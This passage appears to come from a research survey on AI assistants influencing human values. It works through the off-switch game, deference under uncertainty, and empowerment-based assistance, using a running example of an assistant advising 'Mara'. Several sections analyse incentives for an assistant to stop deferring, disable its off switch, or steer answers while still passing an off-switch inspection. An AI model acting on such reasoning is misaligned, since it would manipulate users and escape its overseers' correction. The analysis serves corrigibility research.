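(x_{t+1}, θ_{t+1}, b_{t+1}) ~ P(· | x_t, θ_t, b_t, a_t, m_t)

Unlike the dynamic-reward model, this one includes beliefs and separates the machine's actions, such as booking an art class, from the interaction structure set by its designers, such as always listing options alphabetically. The machine tries to increase its estimate of the person's well-being over the whole path, but may use only policies that satisfy five constraints.

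| Constraint | What it requires | What someone still has to choose |
|---|---|---|
| Inner coherence | Conflict between the layers, added up over time, stays below a limit | How to represent the layers, and the limit |
| Reflective endorsement | At the end, the person doesn't strongly prefer another path she could have taken | The end date, how to ask her, and the limit |
| Bounded influence | Her preferences stay close to a baseline path, both at each step and in total | The baseline, the measure of distance, and two limits |
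| Epistemic integrity | Factual errors in the beliefs behind her preferences don't grow on average | Which beliefs count, and what evidence to check them against |
| Empowerment under uncertainty | The less sure the machine is of her preferences, the more it protects her future options | The formula itself, which Kanwal and Tran don't supply |

Epistemic integrity is the easiest to measure. Suppose Mara thinks there is an 80% chance that the council will let newcomers speak. The Brier score, a standard measure of forecasting error, squares the gap between her forecast and the outcome, so she scores 0.04 if the council lets them speak and 0.64 if it doesn't. Researchers could compare the average scores of people with and without the assistant. They can also measure influence with randomised experiments like the one by Rahman and colleagues. Surveys can measure endorsement, with the weakness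 already described. Coherence is harder to measure because researchers would first have to separate Mara's layers and work out what each would recommend.

Kanwal and Tran report no experiments, so it is unknown whether a machine that met all five constraints could still be useful. Their measure of influence also has a gap. At each step, it is the distance

d(E_π[θ_t], E_π₀[θ_t])

between her average preferences under the machine's policy π and under the baseline policy π₀. Suppose Mara would stay at 0 without help, on a scale where positive numbers favour painting and negative numbers favour politics. If the machine tosses a coin and makes her either a devoted painter at +4 or a devoted politician at −4, her average is still 0. The formula then records no influence, although the machine has changed her whichever way the coin lands. Comparing the whole range of possible outcomes would fix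 this.

The constraints also give uneven protection. The assistant that spent six months weaning Mara off the library told her nothing false. Her layers may conflict less afterwards, her beliefs are no less accurate, and by winter she endorses the result. Only the limit on influence clearly rules this out, and that limit depends on the baseline. Kanwal and Tran accept that a baseline of no intervention suits cases of manipulation but not addiction or discrimination, where leaving someone's preferences alone may preserve the harm. For an AI tutor, they suggest a human tutor as the baseline.

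### Standards that can change, and standards for a role

Spizzirri thinks no fixed list of standards will be enough. A specification is any formal statement of what a machine should aim at. It becomes dangerous when it closes, meaning that it stops responding to the process it governs. Spizzirri distinguishes four kinds of closure. The machine's internal parameters, its objective, or the concepts by which it understands values can be fixed, or human oversight can lapse or become a formality. A system counts as closed if both its objective and its concepts are fixed, even if its parameters keep changing, so retraining it every month only replaces one closed specification with another.

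The concept of consent, for example, may need to change. Developers might train an assistant to get consent, defined as explicit approval, before it does anything important. If the assistant cultivates users' trust over months of friendly conversation, they may approve things they would once have refused. Those approvals would still count as consent under the original definition, but an open system could learn that approval gained this way is suspect.

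But openness gives up the protection of uninfluenceable learning. If people's reactions can revise the machine's concept of consent, and the machine can influence those reactions, it may end up with whichever concept suits it. Spizzirri acknowledges that the process could be manipulated and that the rules for monitoring it could themselves become closed to revision. Spizzirri replies that people can watch such problems develop and intervene, as psychologists do with children's moral development. The comparison is less reassuring for a machine that talks to millions of people, because it has much more power than a child to change the norms of those watching it. Spizzirri leaves open whether anyone can build such a system.

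Zhi-Xuan and colleagues look for standards in social roles instead. A system with a narrow job should meet the criteria for that job, and a general assistant should live up to the ideal of a good assistant. Everyone with a relevant stake would negotiate these norms. They envision many systems that follow different norms, and reject the aim of building a single system to serve humanity's combined preferences.

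This gives Mara's assistant something to learn even though she has no preference. Most people would expect a good adviser to mention both projects, admit that it is better at helping with one of them, and avoid committing her to a year of either on a hunch. The assistant can be uncertain about these expectations in the ordinary way because they already exist.

However, the norms of a role can be bad. A careers adviser in the 1950s could have met every accepted standard of the job while steering girls away from engineering. Negotiation should help, because the girls would have a say. But if they had never expected to become engineers, they might have agreed to the norm, because people can stop wanting what they think they can't have.

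### A teacher, a feed and an assistant

Three cases show how a way of forming values can meet one of these standards and fail another. A music teacher gives a nine-year-old pupil a lasting taste for string quartets. A video feed trained to maximise viewing time gives Finley a taste for jazz. Mara's assistant, which is better at buying paint than at lobbying, describes painting as making something of her own and politics as long meetings in a cold hall. Both descriptions are true. Mara chooses painting and is glad. If the assistant had described politics as keeping the village alive and painting as hours alone with her mistakes, she would have chosen politics and been just as glad.

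| Question | Teacher | Feed | Assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the person choose to be influenced? | No, the lessons are compulsory | No | She asked for help, but not for this |
| Can the person stop or redirect it? | Only after the lessons end | Yes, but compulsive use makes it harder | Yes, if she notices |
| Would it still work if the person understood it? | Yes | Often | Probably not |
| Is the person glad afterwards? | Probably | Perhaps | Yes, with either description |
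| Do the norms of the role allow it? | Yes | People dispute what they are | No |

The pupil has less control than Finley, yet most people would think the teacher did something good. The teacher can say openly what the lessons are for, parents and schools broadly accept this aim, and the pupil gradually learns to judge the music without the teacher's help. Ammann's standard of self-direction therefore needs adjusting for children, who can't yet direct much of their own education. A strict limit on influence would also count against the best teachers, because they change their pupils most.

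The feed exposes a weakness in the test for covert influence, because many people keep watching a feed even when they know it is designed to keep them watching. Finley's viewing time can't show that the feed is good for him either, because the feed helped create his wish to watch. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) concludes that engagement should never be the only measure of welfare for a system that adapts to its users. As a system gains power over people's preferences, the paper would require more evidence of reflective endorsement, more disclosure, more ways to contest and reverse the system's effects, and measures of well-being that don't depend on use. Researchers could ask Finley about jazz after a month away from the feed, when its influence should be weaker.

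Mara is like Thomas, a patient in Sunstein's paper who follows his doctor's advice about an operation whichever way the doctor frames it. The assistant could give her both descriptions of both projects, which would remove most of the slant. It would still have to mention one project first, and Pettigrew cites experiments in which people without strong preferences tended to choose whichever option they encountered first. If the order decided Mara's choice, the influence would be covert, since she would hardly accept the order of a list as her reason for taking up painting. The assistant could set the order by tossing a coin and tell her that it had done so. The order might still affect her choice, but the assistant would no longer be using it to get the choice it prefers.

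### Who sets the standards?

Standards for good influence are values too. Requiring that people can stop a change, for instance, puts self-direction above obedience or tradition. If people construct their values, they also construct these standards, and a machine can influence the standards they construct. Elsa's cult could teach her that nobody truly loves jazz without surrendering to it, and she would then approve of how it recruited her. An assistant whose goals were hindered by disclosure could gradually persuade its users that disclosure was tedious. If it learned its standards for influence from those users, its learning would again be riggable, this time through the standards themselves.

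Spizzirri argues that preferences about how to settle conflicts between values conflict with one another just as values do, so either someone chooses arbitrarily or the questions never end. Constructivists might suggest having the machine run the right procedure for constructing values. Spizzirri replies that Korsgaard, T. M. Scanlon and Habermas disagree about what the procedure produces, and that no data about people's behaviour can show whose version is correct.

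One reply is that a designer could require only a few procedural minimums: the assistant doesn't deceive Mara, tells her when it has a stake in her choice, lets her stop, and gives her somewhere else to complain. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) argues that people must be able to challenge important decisions through procedures they recognise, even when an AI system's prediction is correct. The paper treats this as a constraint that efficiency can't outweigh. Such rules aren't neutral, since a community that forbids its members to listen to outsiders would reject them. But people with very different values need something like them to find out when they have been misled, as Habermas thought participants in a discussion do. The rules assume much less than a theory of what an ideal Mara would want, but they also settle less, because two honest assistants could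 follow them and still lead her to different projects.

Wide agreement can support somewhat stronger standards. People don't need a shared theory of autonomy to agree that the cult wronged Elsa, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues rely on such agreement. It is good evidence only if people reached it fairly independently. If most of them talked the question through with the same few AI models, their consensus might have come from the models. Designers could rely on what people agreed on before they had AI assistants, but those people had no reason to discuss whether months of friendly conversation can spoil someone's consent.

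The remaining reply is that any starting standards will be partly arbitrary, but people must be able to revise them. Ammann concedes that nobody can judge influence from outside the history that formed their own values, and hopes for processes that sometimes push people beyond that history. This reply doesn't end the regress, but it gives designers a reason to treat some kinds of influence as worse than others. For example, Mara can still notice later that something went wrong if an assistant changes her taste in music, but she may not if it makes her unwilling to hear criticism of the assistant.

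So the ability to revise needs more protection than the other standards. A designer could, for example, forbid the assistant to relax its rule on disclosure until users had discussed the change without its help and approved it. Choosing to protect revision is still a value judgment, and someone already certain of having the right values might see no need for it. The safeguard also works only if people continue to have some discussions without the assistant.

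## Whether the machine still has a reason to let people decide

People can revise a machine's standards only if the machine lets them interfere with it. A machine that is uncertain about its objective was supposed to have a reason to allow this, because it can learn something from a person who wants to stop it. It's less clear that this reason holds when the person's values are still forming.

### The off-switch game

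*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) reduces the idea to a single decision. A robot is considering an action but doesn't know how much the action is worth to a human. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off. Switching off is worth 0, whether the robot or the human does it.

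Suppose Mara's assistant is deciding whether to enroll her in a year-long painting course. It has a credence of 0.6 that the course is worth +4 to her and 0.4 that it is worth −6. Enrolling her without asking has an expected value of 0.6 × 4 − 0.4 × 6 = 0, the same as switching itself off. If Mara knows the true value, she will say yes when it is +4 and no when it is −6, so deferring to her is worth 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 0 = 2.4. The assistant does best by asking her and leaving its off switch alone.

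Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to a human who always chooses correctly is never worse than the alternatives. It is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad.

Now suppose Mara gives the wrong answer with probability e. Deferring is then worth 0.6 × 4 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 6 × e = 2.4 − 4.8e, which stays above 0 until she is wrong half the time. But the assistant tolerates this many mistakes only because it starts out undecided. The more confident it is that the course is good for her, the fewer it should tolerate:

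| Credence that the course is worth +4 | Value of acting at once | Value of deferring | Deferring is better if Mara errs less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0 | 2.4 − 4.8e | 50% of the time |
| 0.9 | 3 | 3.6 − 4.2e | 14% of the time |
| 0.99 | 3.9 | 3.96 − 4.02e | 1.5% of the time |

We sometimes want a machine not to defer to people. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer its passenger an off switch. Designers could make a machine defer more by making it less certain than its evidence warrants, but it would then be less useful. The researchers found that this loss grows when the machine has more actions to choose from.

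### Why a machine might not ask

Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, argues that uncertainty about preferences doesn't guarantee deference. The argument for asking people resembles I. J. Good's theorem that free information never makes a decision worse in expectation. But the theorem covers only agents that maximise expected value and are certain they will update by Bayes' rule. A machine that gives extra weight to worst cases may prefer to avoid evidence that could mislead it. Exact updating is also computationally intractable, so a realistic machine should allow some chance that it will update wrongly, and Neth has shown that this can make it rational to refuse free information.

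Machines that use a range of probabilities instead of a single number can also have reason to avoid information. Williams's account of decisions under indeterminacy gives an agent such a range for unsettled values, so a machine built to handle those values properly might lose some of its reason to ask about them.

Neth's other objection, that people can answer wrongly, applies even to a machine that meets all of Good's conditions. Rob, an AI assistant, is considering booking Alice an expensive hotel, and thinks its value to her is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. Booking at once is worth 40 on average. If Alice always answers correctly, she says yes 90% of the time, and the hotel is then worth 45 on average, so asking is worth 40.5. Since asking gains only 0.5, Rob should book without asking if more than about 1.2% of her answers are wrong.

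The example also shows that Rob could learn from Alice's answer without deferring to it. With an error rate of 2%, the booking still has an expected value of about 2.8 after Alice says no, so if Rob could hear her answer and then decide for itself, it would book the hotel anyway.

One reply is that Neth's Alice is equally likely to err whether the hotel is wonderful or merely acceptable, whereas Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model people who err mostly when little is at stake. Suppose Alice always answers wrongly when the hotel is worth between −1 and 1 to her, and never otherwise. She is still wrong 2% of the time, but she loses so little by her mistakes that asking is worth 40.49, and Rob should ask. This reply is weaker if Alice lies or deceives herself, as Neth suggests people sometimes do, because those errors can be large. Rob's decision also still depends on its prior. Deference was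 supposed to protect people when designers specify the objective badly, but Neth points out that the prior may be just as hard to specify.

Better-informed people don't always get more say. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) gives an example in which an assistant wants to run some code. The assistant knows which of two types the code is, and the user knows something about her operating system. If she knows only whether she has the newest version, the best plan is for the assistant to ask every time, for an expected payoff of 1. If she knows the exact version, the best plan has an expected payoff of 4/3, but the assistant asks about only one type of code and runs the other without asking. She can't see the code's type, so her answers are more useful when the assistant asks about only one type.

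### When the answer creates the value

So far, the course has had a fixed value that Mara might report wrongly. Neth mentions that Rob's proposal could change Alice's preferences, but sets this possibility aside. Suppose instead that Mara's answer determines the course's value, roughly as Chang thinks a commitment can. If she says yes, the course is worth +4, and if she says no, it would have been worth −6. She has a 0.6 chance of saying yes if left to herself.

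Mara can't be wrong now, so e is 0 and deferring is worth 2.4. No machine can overrule her on the grounds that it knows better, so deferring to her is safe by definition. But the assistant now has something to gain by influencing her answer.

| What the assistant does | Mara's answer reports the value | Mara's answer creates the value |
|---|---|---|
| Asks, and leaves the answer to her | 2.4 | 2.4 |
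| Makes sure she will say yes, then asks | 0 | 4 |

If the value is fixed, the assistant learns nothing from a guaranteed yes and enrols her even when the course is bad for her. It loses 2.4 by interfering with her answer, so it has a reason to keep that answer honest. If her answer creates the value, the assistant gains 1.6 by interfering. It still proposes the course, waits for her reply and would stop if she said no, so an inspector who tested the off switch would find that it worked.

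The assistant has this incentive even if it can't guarantee her answer. Each percentage point it adds to the chance of a yes is worth 0.04, so describing the course warmly is worth 0.4 if it raises the chance from 60% to 70%.

The assistant's designers still need standards for influence even if only a freely given yes creates the value. Suppose a yes that the assistant has manufactured leaves the course worth −6, so that manufacturing one is its worst option. The assistant then needs a test for whether a yes is free, and it gains from any influence the test misses. A path-specific assistant gets no credit for gains that come through changing Mara, so it would value both ways of asking at 2.4 and have no reason to steer her.

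### People who are finding out what they like

People often discover what they want by trying things, rather than knowing it beforehand or creating it by answering. In the assistive bandit model from 2019, the payoffs are fixed and only the person sees them. Chan and colleagues tested it on simulated people, who had 50 rounds and four options that each paid either 1 or nothing, with fixed but unknown probabilities. One of these people stayed with an option after a win and switched at random after a loss. Alone, this person would keep going back to bad options forever. But each option the person suggests to the robot reveals whether the last round paid, so a robot that knows the rule can work out which option is best. With a trained robot, the pair scored 3.5 points less than they would have by always taking the best option. This was nearly as good as a near-optimal learner working alone,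 which lost 3.2. The pair's loss doubled when the robot assumed that the person already knew what she liked.

The robot has to understand how the person's suggestions reflect what she has learned. Hadfield-Menell reports in his dissertation that a robot can perform arbitrarily badly if it misreads the suggestions.

*Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (Giles and Chan, 2020) found that a beginner's choices can reveal more about her preferences than an expert's. If two levers are each equally likely to deliver an apple or a banana, someone who knows this has no reason to favour either lever, so her choices don't reveal which fruit she likes. A beginner who likes apples tends to repeat her choice after getting an apple and change it after getting a banana. But in a small grid world with 25 possible reward functions, an observer that treated a beginner as an expert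 learned very little. After 181 attempts, its credence in the true function was barely above the initial 4%.

In the most recent theoretical work, *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study how much an observer can learn from a person's choices alone. They assume that the person sees her own rewards and that these come from a fixed true reward function. If their only other assumption is that her average loss per step shrinks to zero, the observer can learn which action is best but not how the others compare. A person who always picks the first option might value it far above the rest or be indifferent between all of them. To recover the whole reward function, they need the stronger assumption that she more often chooses options she currently estimates to be better, and that these estimates approach the truth. They acknowledge that this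 is not a realistic model of people's limits.

If Mara settles on painting and never returns to the council, the assistant could therefore learn that she prefers painting but not by how much. It couldn't tell whether she should go back to politics if the class fee doubled.

Chan, Giles, Abdel Sadek and their colleagues assume that the person has a true reward to discover. If trial sessions instead gave Mara a new taste for painting, an assistant using one of their methods would infer that she had liked it all along. Researchers could test for this by giving similar people the sessions in different orders. If the order affected what people settled on even after long experience of both projects, the sessions would be shaping their tastes as well as revealing them.

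### When the machine has learned enough

Yudkowsky objects that deference based on uncertainty would not last. If a machine lets people correct it only because they know something about its objective that it doesn't, the machine would do even better to learn what they know. It could then pursue the objective without them. He calls this the problem of fully updated deference.

The mathematics of the off-switch game supports him. As the robot's uncertainty shrinks, the advantage of deferring falls to zero. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) includes a similar result, in which a machine that is certain never does best by deferring to a person who makes mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their model makes the human's choice the only source of information. If there were other sources, the robot might disable its off switch, consult them and then decide.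 For example, suppose Mara errs 5% of the time. Asking her about the course is then worth 2.4 − 4.8 × 0.05 = 2.16. If the assistant could learn the course's true value from her old diaries, and reading them reduced its payoff by 0.1, it would get 2.3 by reading them instead of asking.

Chan and colleagues' robot did something similar. In one version of their experiment, it could choose an option itself or let the person choose. After training, it first tried the options so that the person could see what reward each one gave. It then let her choose until it could tell which she liked best, and made the remaining choices itself.

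A machine that is certain about what Mara wants is dangerous if it is wrong, perhaps because its prior left out something she cares about. It would then treat her attempts to stop it as mistakes. A defender can say that certainty is harmless because a machine that really knows what she wants will do it, but this defense assumes that the machine is right.

Values that keep forming could give the machine a reason to let people decide, because it would have new things to learn. Suppose the assistant is certain today that the course is worth +4 to Mara, but each month the value has a 1% chance of switching between +4 and −6, for reasons the assistant can't predict or influence. If she still errs 5% of the time, asking her becomes worthwhile once the chance that the course is now bad for her passes about 3.4%. The assistant would therefore rely on its own judgment for three months and ask her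 again in the fourth.

This protection is weak if the machine can predict or control the changes. A machine that can forecast Mara's tastes has little to learn by asking, even about tastes she hasn't formed yet. A machine that can influence her tastes can remove its uncertainty by making them easier to predict. People most need this protection from more capable machines, but it is likely to be weakest there because those machines will probably be better at both forecasting and influencing tastes.

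Designers could instead reward the machine for letting Mara decide, whether or not it learns anything from her answer. Suppose they add 2 points whenever she makes the choice herself. An assistant that is certain the course is worth 4 then gets 4 for enrolling her and 6 − 4e for asking, so it asks as long as she is right more than half the time. This reason to ask doesn't weaken as the assistant learns. But if the choice still counts as hers when the assistant has made sure she will say yes, the assistant gets the full 6 by making sure she does.

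### Helping without guessing the goal

Another approach is to stop inferring a reward and try to leave people with more power to act. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, train an assistant to maximise a person's effective empowerment, which measures how much her present action affects what happens later:

E = Σ_t γ^t I(a_t; s⁺ | s_t)

Here a_t is the person's action at time t, s_t is the present state and s⁺ is a later one. I is the mutual information between a_t and s⁺, the average amount by which knowing the action reduces uncertainty about the later state. γ is the discount factor, as in an assistance game. If Mara is equally likely to choose either project and gets whichever she chooses, her choice carries 1 bit of information about the later state. If the assistant has filled her diary so that she will paint no matter what she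 chooses, her choice carries no information about it.

This resembles the economists' preference for flexibility, but the assistant doesn't need a list of tastes the person might develop. Myers and colleagues prove that, for an assistant that looks far enough ahead, greater effective empowerment guarantees a higher minimum for the person's reward, averaged over a wide spread of possible goals. The guarantee may not hold for the particular goal she has. The proof assumes that she chooses better actions more often and that every state is reachable.

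They tested the method on simulated people in a grid world with movable obstacles and in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game. In a cramped kitchen, their assistant scored 91, compared with 39 for one that inferred the person's reward and 69 for one that acted at random. Because the reward-inferring assistant did worse than the random one, beating it isn't strong evidence against inferring rewards in general.

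In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) adapted the idea to language models that help people write code. Text that is easy to predict gives the writer little influence over what comes next, so the assistant should write it for her and stop when she has a real decision to make. The researchers cut finished programs at random points and used a language model to find the longest continuation of each whose probability stayed above a threshold. They then trained the assistant to suggest only that continuation.

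Eighteen programmers tried this assistant and an ordinary model whose suggestions had a length limit, without knowing which was which.

| | Empowerment assistant | Ordinary model |
|---|---|---|
| Share who would rather use it | 78% | 22% |
| Suggestions per person | About 208 | About 333 |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Average length in characters | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

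The results suggest that people like an assistant that interrupts less and assumes less. The study was small, though, and covered only competitive programming problems, which have a fixed goal. Its threshold was also low, a probability of 1/16 by the paper's formula. An assistant trained this way could pick one of three equally likely options when the programmer might well want to choose herself. A higher threshold wouldn't fully solve the problem, because a predictable choice can still be important. If nine out of ten people like Mara took up painting, a similar assistant might fill in "painting" for her as if it were routine code.

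Giving one person more power can take power from others. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) describes a scheduling assistant that keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms for a manager, which makes it harder for everyone else to plan. Its experiments used grid worlds containing a user, a bystander and an assistant that could move boxes. The assistant reduced the bystander's influence, compared with a reference assistant, in 27% to 96% of the worlds, depending on the conditions. More capable assistants didn't always do more harm, and the harm depended strongly on the assistant's objective.

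Even for one person, more options aren't always better. Myers and colleagues acknowledge that having a child leaves a family with fewer choices of holiday, and that an assistant shouldn't discourage people from having children for that reason. A related problem is that their measure falls when a person makes up her mind, because it depends on what she tends to do. If Mara becomes 90% likely to choose painting, her choice carries only about 0.47 bits, although both projects remain open to her. An assistant that maximised this number would have a reason to keep her undecided.

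The same feature discourages the assistant from making sure Mara says yes. When she has a 0.6 chance of agreeing to the course, her answer carries about 0.97 bits, and a guaranteed yes carries none. The original 2005 definition of empowerment avoids the problem with commitment by measuring how much influence a person's actions could have, regardless of how she actually behaves. By that measure, Mara keeps her full 1 bit after committing to painting, but she also keeps it if the assistant has talked her into painting and left the council open to her. Effective empowerment falls whether Mara commits on her own or the assistant persuades her, and the original measure stays the same in both cases, so an assistant can't use either measure to tell whether Mara made up her own mind.
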